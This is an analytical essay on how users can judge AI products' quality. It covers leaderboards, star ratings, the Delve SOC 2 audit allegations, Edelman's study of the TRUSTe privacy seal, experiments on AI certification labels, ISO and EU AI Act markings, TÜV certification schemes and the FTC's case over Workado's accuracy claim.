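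Arena has strong reasons not to sell places on the leaderboard. Its evaluations are worth buying only while people trust the ranking. Its customers are also competitors, so favouring one would anger the rest. Arena publishes the code that calculates the ratings and some of the votes, which lets outside researchers check part of its work. Nothing in the dispute over Llama 4 suggests that Arena altered votes for anyone.

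The greater risk is in Arena's rules, which determine how many private variants a company may test, how often each model appears and what data its maker receives. Singh and colleagues estimated that even before Arena began selling evaluations, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all its data. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That may be true, but Arena now also has a financial reason to keep rules that large developers like, a conflict similar to that of auditors paid by the firms they audit. Constantin reports that the revenue depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring, so an unhappy customer can cut its spending quickly.

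Ordinary users can't tell whether Arena chose a rule for scientific or commercial reasons. If Arena published the number of private variants and all their scores, outsiders could correct for selection themselves. This disclosure would also be evidence of Arena's independence, because its largest customers have the most to lose from it.

### Stars, usage and brands

An app store's star rating is weaker evidence than a leaderboard, though it is easier to find. The raters know which product they are judging, and they may be rating its price, its design or how often it crashes. Even if they rate honestly, a user can learn little from the average about whether a chatbot's medical answers are right.

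Fake reviews can also distort the average more easily when an app is new, because fewer are needed. If an app has 200 honest ratings averaging 3.8 stars, 100 fake five-star reviews would raise the average to 4.2. An app with 200,000 ratings would need 100,000 fakes for the same effect, so the number of ratings is worth checking along with the average. A user can also look for a sudden burst of vague praise in the reviews, but can't confirm that any reviewer used the app. Li and Aral found, using invented "found this helpful" percentages, that people respond to ratings they cannot check.

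Star ratings can change even when quality doesn't. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do, and that existing ratings affect who posts next. On one online labour market, average scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. Arena voters instead became harsher towards unchanged models. An old four-star average and a new one may therefore mean different things, and a chatbot's falling rating doesn't prove that the chatbot has become worse.

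A ranking based on what people pay to use may be harder to fake. Willison discusses OpenRouter, a service through which developers use models from many companies, and its ranking of models by how much text they process. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that OpenRouter's customers have real tasks and their own private tests, so their choices reflect both ability and cost. But one very large customer could shift the ranking by changing models, and a cheap model that suits bulk work may not suit someone who wants careful advice.

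A brand can be evidence of quality because a well-known company loses more than an unknown one when it misleads people. Meta did suffer consequences for Llama 4. LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved. When Meta introduced its next model, Muse Spark, a year later, Fortune (2026) mentioned the manipulated results and treated the new scores as provisional until independent experts had tested them.

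A company's brand protects users only if someone is likely to catch the company misleading them. Anyone could download the released Llama 4 model and compare its answers with those on Arena, and the difference became public within days. Most chatbots run on their companies' own servers, where outsiders can't inspect the model, so it would be harder to prove that a company had swapped one model for another.

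## The Delve audit reports and the TRUSTe privacy seal

Users can't inspect a company's servers, but the company can hire someone to inspect them and show customers the result. The result is useful only if the inspector really looks and sometimes objects. Delve is a startup that prepares other companies, many of them AI companies, for security audits. In March 2026, anonymous writers who say they were its customers accused it of writing the auditors' conclusions in advance (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The dispute is still unsettled. The evidence is clearer for an older scheme, the TRUSTe privacy seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, counted how many websites with the seal behaved badly.

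### What a SOC 2 report covers

The audit is usually SOC 2, which Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* describes as a security audit standard for service organisations such as cloud software companies. It is voluntary, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the rules. The company under audit chooses and pays the licensed accounting firm that issues the report.

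A report usually has five parts:

- the auditor's opinion
- a signed statement by the company's managers that their account is accurate
- the company's description of its product and its security
- a list of security measures, called controls, with the auditor's tests and results
- anything the company wants to add, such as why a control failed

The company writes its own description and proposes the controls. The auditor must design the tests and reach the conclusions independently, because otherwise readers have only the company's word. In a Type II audit, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period, which was three months for many of Delve's customers.

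Most readers of these audit reports are other businesses. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that buyers ask for a SOC 2 report before they sign and that AI startups lose deals without one, though the article is about an advertising campaign by a company that sells help with such audits.

The people whose data is at stake almost never see the report. It contains network diagrams and other details that could help an attacker, so companies share it in confidence. Someone who dictates private letters to an app sees only a badge or a "trust page", a public list of the company's security measures. The badge doesn't show what the auditor examined. A SOC 2 audit can cover five subjects, including privacy, but only security is compulsory, so a company can have the badge without an audit of its privacy practices. The audit also doesn't test whether an AI system's answers are right.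 Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), points out that even for security, a Type II report was never meant as a guarantee, because it covers only certain controls over a limited period.

### What the leaked files contained

Delve promised to cut audit preparation from months to days. Its customers included Lovable, whose AI builds apps from written requests, and Wispr Flow, a dictation app. In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports was open to the public. DeepDelver analysed the files and published the accusations three months later.

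DeepDelver's figure of 493 out of 494 reports counts the SOC 2 files that contain one clumsy sentence about scanning devices. Sharing that sentence doesn't make two reports nearly identical. It appears in each company's own description, a part of the report that other compliance platforms also help customers write. The 494 files also weren't all separate audits, because they included repeated attempts and tests in which someone had typed "sdf" as a company's name.

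The auditor's part of the reports is much stronger evidence. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II files contained the same tests and the same results. In every file, the auditor could not test certain controls because there had been no security incident, no significant change of staff and no departing customer. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word every time. The result listed under cyber insurance was that no incident had occurred, with no indication of whether the company was insured.

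If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 companies did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. Some of the files may be duplicates, but even for 100 companies the chance would be only 0.6%.

Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the customer had described its company. The one report without the clumsy sentence came from a customer that had written its own, much more detailed description, but it had the same tests and results as the others. DeepDelver also compared drafts with final reports and found that the auditor had only added a digital signature.

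Identical text doesn't prove that nobody checked, because an auditor could test every control, find no problems and sign the standard wording. But the wording would then have to be true, and DeepDelver says much of it was false for its own company. It says the standard results described daily backups and regular board meetings, and the company had neither. Readers can't check this, because the company is anonymous. DeepDelver also admits that the company adopted minutes of a board meeting that never took place, and said nothing when a customer received false answers about the company's security.

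### Delve's denial and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company issues reports. It said that Delve collects evidence and provides a draft, and independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It also said that customers could choose their own auditor. Delve attributed the similar wording to shared standards and the auditors' templates, and described its ready-made minutes and policies as starting points that customers had to edit.

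In April, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered free new audits, stopped all automation involving the auditors' work and removed audit firms that did not meet its standards, though Kaushik did not name them. He also blamed a "malicious attack" by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied its data.

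Kaushik's statement includes a screenshot of what he says is the attacker copying Delve's audit spreadsheet, so both sides agree that the spreadsheet is real and that Delve supplied drafts based on templates. If the files were stolen, that would not make them less genuine. The two sides disagree about whether the auditors tested anything before signing. Shared standards can explain why companies have the same controls, but not why hundreds of them got the same results, down to a missing word. The changes Delve made are consistent with the accusations, but a company losing its customers' confidence might have made them even if the accusations were false.

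Investors and customers acted before the allegations against Delve were proven. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that the startup investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and the AI company 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms. Scape, another customer, told its users in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true, since a product can be secure even if its audit was worthless, but users of such a product have no more evidence of its security than they had before the audit.

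Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* reports that several law firms are investigating a data breach at the AI recruiting company Mercor. It says the breach exposed the data of 40,000 people and blames Mercor's trust in Delve, but the blog also advertises one of Delve's competitors. To blame the breach on a bad audit, a court would need evidence that a proper audit would have found the weakness the attackers used.

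No regulator or accounting body appears to have published a finding on the reports by late 2026, so the central accusation remains unproven. In August, RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compared the whole market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint has a commercial interest in that market, but its warning suggests the doubts had spread beyond one startup.

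### Which signs were public

Anyone could see some of the signs that DeepDelver describes, but seeing others required a copy of a report or the leaked files. Most of the signs have a possible innocent explanation.

| Sign | Who could notice it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 321 of 322 customers' trust pages listed the same 51 controls | Anyone who opened a few of the pages | The customers followed one standard list |
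| Audit firms' American addresses led to mailboxes or virtual offices | Anyone who looked up the addresses | The staff worked elsewhere |
| The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 in one negotiation, with a second certification included | Companies buying the service | Automation made the work cheap |
| A test result for insurance did not mention insurance | Anyone with one report | Someone made a copying mistake |
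| Different companies had the same test results | Anyone with several reports | The auditor found no problems |
| Drafts contained conclusions before the company had described itself | People with the leaked files | The auditor would replace the text later |

An ordinary user could have seen only the first two signs, and neither is strong evidence. Honest companies that follow the same standard may publish the same list. According to DeepDelver, the trust pages were misleading because they appeared fully completed before a customer had done any work, and only customers could see that.

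Business buyers could check more. Some asked DeepDelver's company for the report from its penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The company's trust page listed a penetration test, but the company had never had one. It lost several deals while it struggled to answer such questions. But DeepDelver writes that many buyers never opened the audit report and just ticked a box.

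Users can't assume that large customers have checked a product, because those customers may be relying on one another. DeepDelver's company had doubts about Delve but signed up partly because Lovable was a customer. By Goldman's formula for a second expert, Lovable's choice was useful evidence only if Lovable would have turned down a bad service.

Even a careful auditor's report can mislead someone who relies on the wrong part. Lovable's auditor, Prescient Assurance, appears to have written its own tests and conclusions. But the report's description came from Delve's template and mentioned protections that Prescient had not tested. A reader should therefore trust only the claims that appear in the list of tests.

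### Why untrustworthy sites wanted the TRUSTe seal

Nobody has counted how many of Delve's customers were insecure, but Edelman had a comparable count for TRUSTe. Websites displayed TRUSTe's seal, often on registration pages, to reassure visitors about their privacy. TRUSTe's members included Microsoft and eBay. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

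Edelman compared TRUSTe's January 2006 member list with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new email address into each registration form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. A site got a poor rating if it sent too much mail, offered harmful programs or linked to other bad sites, and Edelman counted such sites as untrustworthy. The sample covered about half a million of the most popular sites.

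| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Chance can't easily explain the TRUSTe result, since the margin of error for the 5.4% runs from about 4% to 7%. Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection.

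Only a site's owners know what they do with visitors' email addresses, so a privacy seal makes some visitors more willing to register, whether or not the site is trustworthy.

The TRUSTe seal may be worth more to a bad site than to an honest one. As an invented example, suppose the seal costs $5,000 a year and brings in 1,000 extra registrations. An honest newsletter that earns $2 from each registration would lose $3,000 by buying the seal, while a site that earns $10 from each by selling the address to many advertisers would gain $5,000. One real member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an address registered there received 485 emails a week.

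A strict certifier would reject untrustworthy sites, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, so these sites could get in as easily as trustworthy ones. If untrustworthy sites also had more reason to apply, they would make up a larger share of TRUSTe's members than of the web as a whole.

Visitors should eventually learn not to trust the seal, but they may learn slowly. TRUSTe's early members were respectable and built a reputation that later members could profit from. Edelman traced the membership back through archived lists. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% for members among the most popular sites, apparently because it covers all members. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and assumed that sites rated untrustworthy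 in 2006 had always been so.

### What the seal should have done to a visitor's trust

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Among untrustworthy sites, 50 of 13,198 had the TRUSTe seal, or 0.38%. Among trustworthy ones, 874 of 516,183 had it, or 0.17%. Therefore

odds of untrustworthiness after seeing the seal = odds before × 0.38% / 0.17% ≈ odds before × 2.2

A visitor who knew only that a site was in the sample should have estimated a 2.5% chance that it was untrustworthy, and raised that to 5.4% after seeing the seal. For a visitor who already had a 20% suspicion, the same likelihood ratio would raise it to about 36%. Almost 95% of the sites with the seal were trustworthy, so the seal alone was not a reason to avoid a site, but visitors who felt safer because of it were mistaken.

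Part of the difference may come from the kinds of sites that applied for the seal. A site with forms and downloads has more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than a page of plain text, and may also have more use for a seal. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, the link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant. A visitor choosing between two online shops should therefore have raised the odds that the one with the seal was untrustworthy, but by a factor of less than 2.2.

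Edelman judged sites by SiteAdvisor's tests, which a site could fail without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Those rules covered what sites disclosed about personal data and how they handled complaints. They did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to bundle advertising software with a download. Edelman replies that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice without studying the rules behind it. This is a reasonable defence of the measure, though Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and had an interest in treating its ratings as a good standard.

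The rival BBBOnLine privacy seal did better. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and to meet about three dozen privacy rules. Three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with the seven expected at the average rate. Chance alone would give three or fewer about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that sites with the seal were more trustworthy than average. Edelman writes that the favourable result also held among sites with forms or downloads, but the table for those sites shows a negative estimate, which is not statistically significant either. The figures do support the conclusion that BBBOnLine's result was not as bad as TRUSTe's.

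### What makes a certificate informative

A certifier has to refuse or expel bad applicants, but TRUSTe reported revoking only two certifications in ten years. To bring the share of untrustworthy sites among its members in the sample down to 2.5%, the share among other sites, it would have had to expel 28 of the 50 untrustworthy members while keeping all the good ones. Even then, a site with the seal would have been no more likely to be trustworthy than a site without it. DeepDelver says that Delve reassured DeepDelver's company by pointing out that no customer had ever failed an audit. That record is a warning sign for buyers, although good preparation could partly explain it.

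Readers also need to know what the certifier found. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after complaints, but New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users. Edelman suggests that regulators could publish complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. A SOC 2 report contains findings, but the public can't read them. A company could publish which subjects were audited and which controls failed without revealing its network diagrams.

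Taking money from the companies they certify doesn't explain everything about how certifiers behave, because websites paid for both seals, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, and the results were very different. But payment does put pressure on a certifier, which earns a fee when it accepts an applicant and nothing when it refuses one. BBBOnLine's strict process was slow and attracted few customers. It had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

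An auditor that gets most of its work through one platform has a second reason to be lenient, because the platform can send its customers to other auditors. DeepDelver estimates that two firms handled more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months. IANS reports that Delve disputes this account and says customers can choose their auditors.

Liability could make certifiers stricter, but TRUSTe and BBBOnLine accepted little of it. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable when they negligently approve a bad site. With Delve, much of the legal risk falls on its customers. Summer Fowler, another expert quoted by IANS, warns that if their certifications are invalid, some customers could face criminal liability under American health-privacy law and fines of up to 4% of global revenue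 under European data-protection law. This risk gives companies a reason to choose a strict auditor only if they expect someone to discover a lax one.

An ordinary user can check a public register most easily. Anyone can copy a seal onto a website, but both TRUSTe and BBBOnLine published lists of their members, so a visitor could confirm that a seal was genuine. The lists also let Edelman test the seals without the certifiers' help. SOC 2 has no public register of reports. A user can look up whether an accounting firm has a licence, but the licence doesn't show whether the firm audited a particular company, or how carefully.

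## Quality marks made for AI products

Neither SOC 2 nor the TRUSTe seal covers whether an AI system works well. Several organisations now offer marks specifically for AI. Such a mark helps users only if it goes mainly to good systems and people take notice of it. Most experiments have tested the second condition.

### The robo-adviser experiment

A robo-adviser is software that invests a customer's money. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. The rest would go into an account where it lost value to inflation and charges. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers:

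- FinBot, a robo-adviser, with no information about its quality
- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV AI.Lab
- FinBot with a statement that its correct functioning had a mathematical proof
- Holger Müller, a human adviser with a professional certificate

The TÜV organisations are German inspection bodies, best known for checking cars. Their AI.Lab exists, but it did not yet certify AI systems when the experiment ran in December 2024 and January 2025.

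| | FinBot, no information | FinBot, certified | FinBot, "proven" | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |
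| Share who invested nothing | 5.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust in FinBot. But people felt they understood the "proven" version better than the one with no information, although the text about the proof did not explain how FinBot chose investments.

The paper's title asks whether a proof is irrelevant to trust but "decisive for investment behavior", because the median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof. That difference could easily be due to chance. The average rose by only about €4,300, and the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly €3,000 to a rise of roughly €12,000. Many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so the median could jump if a few of them chose the next round sum up. The "proven" FinBot also had the largest share of people who invested nothing.

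Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals may affect people's behaviour without their realising it. Their results are weak evidence for this, since people who reported more trust also tended to invest more, whichever adviser they had. The money was also imaginary, and people might examine a certificate more closely when their own savings are at stake.

Investment results affected participants' ratings much more than the certificate or the proof did. The researchers told half the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. On €50,000, that is a profit of about €30,500 or a loss of about €7,100. Dependability ratings averaged 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, even though the researchers told participants that the result was partly due to the market. One such result is poor evidence of an adviser's skill.

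The experiment can't show whether a mark helps people choose a good adviser, because it didn't offer participants a good FinBot and a bad one to choose between. Participants also had a reason to ignore the certificate, since it appeared beside a warning that certification did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly.

### What a proof would cover

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. Tausch and colleagues give an example for a robo-adviser. Part of it is

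for every possible customer x: if x is risk-averse, then f(x) is low-risk

where f(x) is the portfolio that the software recommends to that customer. A tester could try a million customers and still miss the one whose unusual answers lead to a risky recommendation. A verification program instead translates the software and the rule into logic and searches for any customer who would break the rule. It either finds one, which gives the developers an error to fix, or proves that none exists.

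Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee than testing can, but only for the property in the specification. A robo-adviser could satisfy the rule above and still choose poor low-risk investments with high fees. The proof also depends on how the developers define "low-risk". Participants in the experiment read a much broader claim, that FinBot reliably delivered the results it was supposed to.

It was reasonable for participants not to trust the "proven" version of FinBot more. Tausch and colleagues expected a proof to be a good signal partly because it takes so much time and computing power that a dishonest firm would struggle to fake it. But any firm can write "proven" on a website, and an ordinary user can't follow the proof. They would need a specialist to confirm that it exists, is valid and applies to the version now running. Only the bank vouched for FinBot's proof, whereas the certificate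 at least came from a well-known outside body.

### Other experiments with labels

Other studies have found mixed results. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and co-authors surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. They also interviewed 12 other people and found that a label could ease worries about data protection more readily than worries about the system's performance. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wischnewski and others in which AI labels had no effect on trust, even when they included a promise of mathematical proof.

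One explanation is that a label raises trust only up to a point, so it adds little to a system that people already trust. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, describe a version where labels also do little for systems that seem very untrustworthy. If either version is right, a seal most helps companies that users have some doubts about. That would be useful if the doubts were mistaken, but it would also attract companies with something to hide, as the TRUSTe seal did.

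A single word can also serve as a label. Some philosophers object to calling AI "trustworthy" because they think it makes sense to trust people but only to rely on machines. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then judge three scenarios in which AI helped with planning, parking or steering. The choice of word made no clear difference to how much people blamed the AI, held it accountable or felt confident using it.

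People who read "trustworthy" rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, the only two significant differences among 13 comparisons. If the word had no effect and the comparisons were independent, two or more significant differences would still appear by chance about one time in seven. If the effect on benevolence is real, users are wrong to infer benevolence from the word, because any company can choose it. The experiment had no group without a label, so it can't show whether either word is better than none.

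A seal can also make people more suspicious of the company displaying it, even if the company is honest. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on website seals with 757 people. People became more sceptical when they thought a seal was unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. Sceptical people felt less protected and mistrusted the company displaying the seal, partly because they inferred that it was trying to manipulate them.

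Lins and colleagues argue that earlier studies made seals look more effective than they are, because researchers often chose famous seals and introduced them favourably. They also cite a survey in which more than half of consumers wrongly believed that a seal's issuer had approved the company's business practices, a belief that may lead them to trust a genuine seal for the wrong reason.

None of these experiments shows that a label raises trust in good systems without also raising it in bad ones. Scharowski and co-authors measured whether trust rose. Dorsch and Deroy changed a word but not the technology. Lins and colleagues come closest because they studied when people reject a seal, but their model concerns how unreliable people think a seal is, and people may distrust the wrong seals.

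A better experiment would give participants real choices between good and bad robo-advisers. In one group, most of the good advisers and few of the bad ones would carry a seal. In another, the researchers would assign the same seal at random. An informative seal should lead people in the first group to put more money with good advisers. If people in the second group followed the random seal just as readily, they would be as easy to mislead as the people in Li and Aral's experiment who believed invented percentages.

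### Certificates for a company's management

The most widely recognised certificate for AI companies is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. *Seeq secures responsible AI certification* (Cassels, 2026) reports a typical case from December 2026, in which an independent assessment confirmed that the software company Seeq operates such a system.

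A company with good procedures is more likely to notice and correct its product's faults. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, and an assessor can approve the procedures without measuring how often a chatbot is wrong. Two companies could both hold the certificate even if one company's chatbot guessed far more often than the other's.

The Japan Deep Learning Association now offers organisations of any size "C certification", a narrower alternative to ISO/IEC 42001, according to *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*, a sponsored interview in the business magazine 日経ビジネス電子版. An applicant must know which AI systems it uses, put someone in charge of their risks, assess those risks and respond to them. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires internal audits and management reviews. The simpler certificate may bring basic precautions to small firms that would never attempt the full standard, but it gives their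 customers less evidence. Approved consultants help applicants write the necessary rules, so customers depend on the association to check that applicants follow them.

### The CE marking

Manufacturers use the CE marking, familiar to European shoppers from toys and kettles, to declare that a product meets the European Union's legal requirements. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, extends the marking to "high-risk" AI systems, and for software it can be digital. The person affected by such a system may never see the product's packaging, for example when an employer uses AI to sort job applications.

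The marking does not always mean that an outsider has checked the system.

| AI system | Who assesses it | Date in the 2024 Act | Latest date in the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related AI in products that already need an outside assessor, such as many medical devices | An outside body | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The company, if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise an outside body | August 2026 | December 2027 |
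| Other listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | The company | August 2026 | December 2027 |

The European Commission proposed the later dates in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The TÜV association tried to influence the negotiations in May 2026, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, 2026). The association represents outside assessors, who gain work when the law requires them. Guides written before the negotiations ended may give the wrong dates.

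An app that assesses photographs of moles would usually need an outside assessor because it is a medical device, but a bank's credit-scoring system would not. General-purpose chatbots and robo-advisers like FinBot are not on the high-risk list, so the lack of a CE marking does not suggest that they are unsafe.

If the law required an outside body to take part in the assessment, that body's four-digit identification number must follow the letters CE. A user can look up the number in the EU's public database to see which body was responsible and what it may assess, but not how well it did the work.

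The EU also needs enough qualified assessors. In *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt*, TÜV-Verband complains that when new EU laws take effect, assessors in some countries can start on time while equally qualified ones elsewhere wait for accreditation. The association has a commercial interest in faster approval, but slow accreditation would also delay manufacturers and leave them fewer assessors to choose from.

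### TÜV tests and private seals

Two years after participants read about FinBot's imaginary certificate, the TÜV organisations are preparing to issue real ones. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, an announcement from November 2026, puts the start of their joint programme in 2027. They tried it out with a software company, the police of the state of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, which works in care. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes the three certificates on offer:

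- AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- AI Risk Coverage examines the risks of a particular use, and assessors check documents and visit the company to see how it limits them.
- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties of the system, such as how well it copes with unexpected inputs.

Only the description of AI Assurance mentions testing how the system behaves, so a user who sees the TÜV name would need to know which certificate the product has. Even AI Assurance covers only selected properties, and a product that gives poor financial advice could still pass a test of unexpected inputs.

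Some TÜV bodies already offer their own AI marks. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* ("tested AI application", 2025) sets out public criteria based on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. The first criteria are that the product is an AI system and that it doesn't use a prohibited practice. A reader can check what the seal is supposed to cover, which is more than a SOC 2 badge allows. But excluding illegal products is a minimal requirement, and TÜV Saarland markets the seal to companies in a brochure as a way to strengthen their customers' trust. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) promotes another certification, TRUSTIFAI.

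Private firms are entering the market too. AIQA Global's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026) announced a "Certified Product Seal" in November. The seal from AIQA, which calls itself the first independent AI governance ratings firm, covers how a company runs the AI in its product, but users could easily mistake it for a verdict on the product's answers. ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* presents an "ethical AI" certification for media and advertising companies. ABC has experience auditing newspaper circulation, but ethics is much harder to measure than the number of copies.

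A broad label such as "transparency" can mislead users. *KI-Training mit Kundendaten?* (Fiedler, 2026) examines a ranking of 500 AI companies by trustworthiness from the website Cybernews. The 18 German companies got almost full marks for transparency, yet 15 of them (83%) did not clearly explain whether they trained their models on users' data. The score measured how open the companies were about their organisation, which may be sensible, but a user worried about private conversations would probably expect a company with high marks for transparency to explain whether it trains on users' data.

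These schemes are too new to have a public record of refusing or expelling bad applicants, so users can't yet judge how strict they are.

### Why AI auditing is not yet a profession

AI auditors have few equivalents of the exams, licences and professional bodies with powers of expulsion that accountants have. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies selling "AI assurance", which means measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. They contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, an average of less than £2 million each. The department called the market "nascent", and independent auditors made up only a small part of it.

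*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, lists the obstacles the department found: auditors have no agreed standard of good work, too few people have the right skills, auditors struggle to get the information they need, and AI changes quickly. These problems make one another worse. An auditor who can't see a company's training data or internal tests can't do a thorough audit, and without an agreed standard, the company can say that a superficial audit is enough.

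The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the department's view that the market is too young to develop "generalisable requirements" for certifying audit firms. Setting requirements too early could favour firms that follow today's procedures over firms that find real faults. But until such requirements exist, users have no simple way to tell a competent AI auditor from an incompetent one. Licences alone would not solve this, since the auditors who signed the reports for Delve's customers were supposed to be licensed.

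The UK government promised in a roadmap to bring together organisations to work towards an AI assurance profession, and to define the skills it would need. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a document of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so a previous administration made those promises.

### An accuracy claim that failed a test

Companies can also advertise quality with an accuracy figure instead of a certificate. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text in independent testing. Workado said it had trained the tool on a wide range of writing, including blog posts, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been prepared only for academic text.

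The difference matters a great deal to anyone accused of using AI because the tool flagged their writing. Suppose a teacher checks a pile of essays, 10% of which are AI-written, and the tool is equally accurate on human-written and AI-written essays. With 98% accuracy, an essay that it flags has an 84% chance of being AI-written. With 53% accuracy, the chance is 11%, barely higher than the 10% chance for an essay picked at random.

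Customers could have discovered this themselves by trying the tool on 20 texts of known origin. A tool with 98% accuracy would almost certainly get at least 18 right, while one with 53% accuracy would do so about once in 2,000 attempts. Few buyers run such a test, and for many products it is impossible. Someone who buys a mole-checking app can't collect 20 photographs with confirmed diagnoses, so they depend on a regulator to test the claim.

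The FTC's final order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers. This gives other companies a reason to keep evidence for their figures, but a regulator can investigate only a few claims and usually acts after people have bought the product.

Regulators can also punish certifiers. Lins and colleagues report that the FTC fined TRUSTe $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites display its seal without adequate checks. That is less than $200 per site, a small fraction of what TRUSTe had charged some sites for one year. A fine that small gives a certifier little financial reason to turn customers away.

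### Whom people want to do the testing

In Germany, the polling firm forsa asked 1,009 people aged 16 and over about AI for a study by the TÜV association. Hesse reports that 55% put most trust in independent testing organisations to check AI for safety, while 6% chose manufacturers. Voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies were important to 73%. The TÜV organisations sell this kind of testing, so they had an interest in the result, but a slight bias in the questions could not explain the gap between 55% and 6%.

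People who work with AI may be more divided over who should certify it. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 practitioners sample labels that rated a model's performance and energy use, based on the EU's energy labels for appliances. The credibility of the body behind a label strongly affected their trust, but some preferred companies to certify themselves and others preferred an outside body. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, so the study can't show how common each opinion is.

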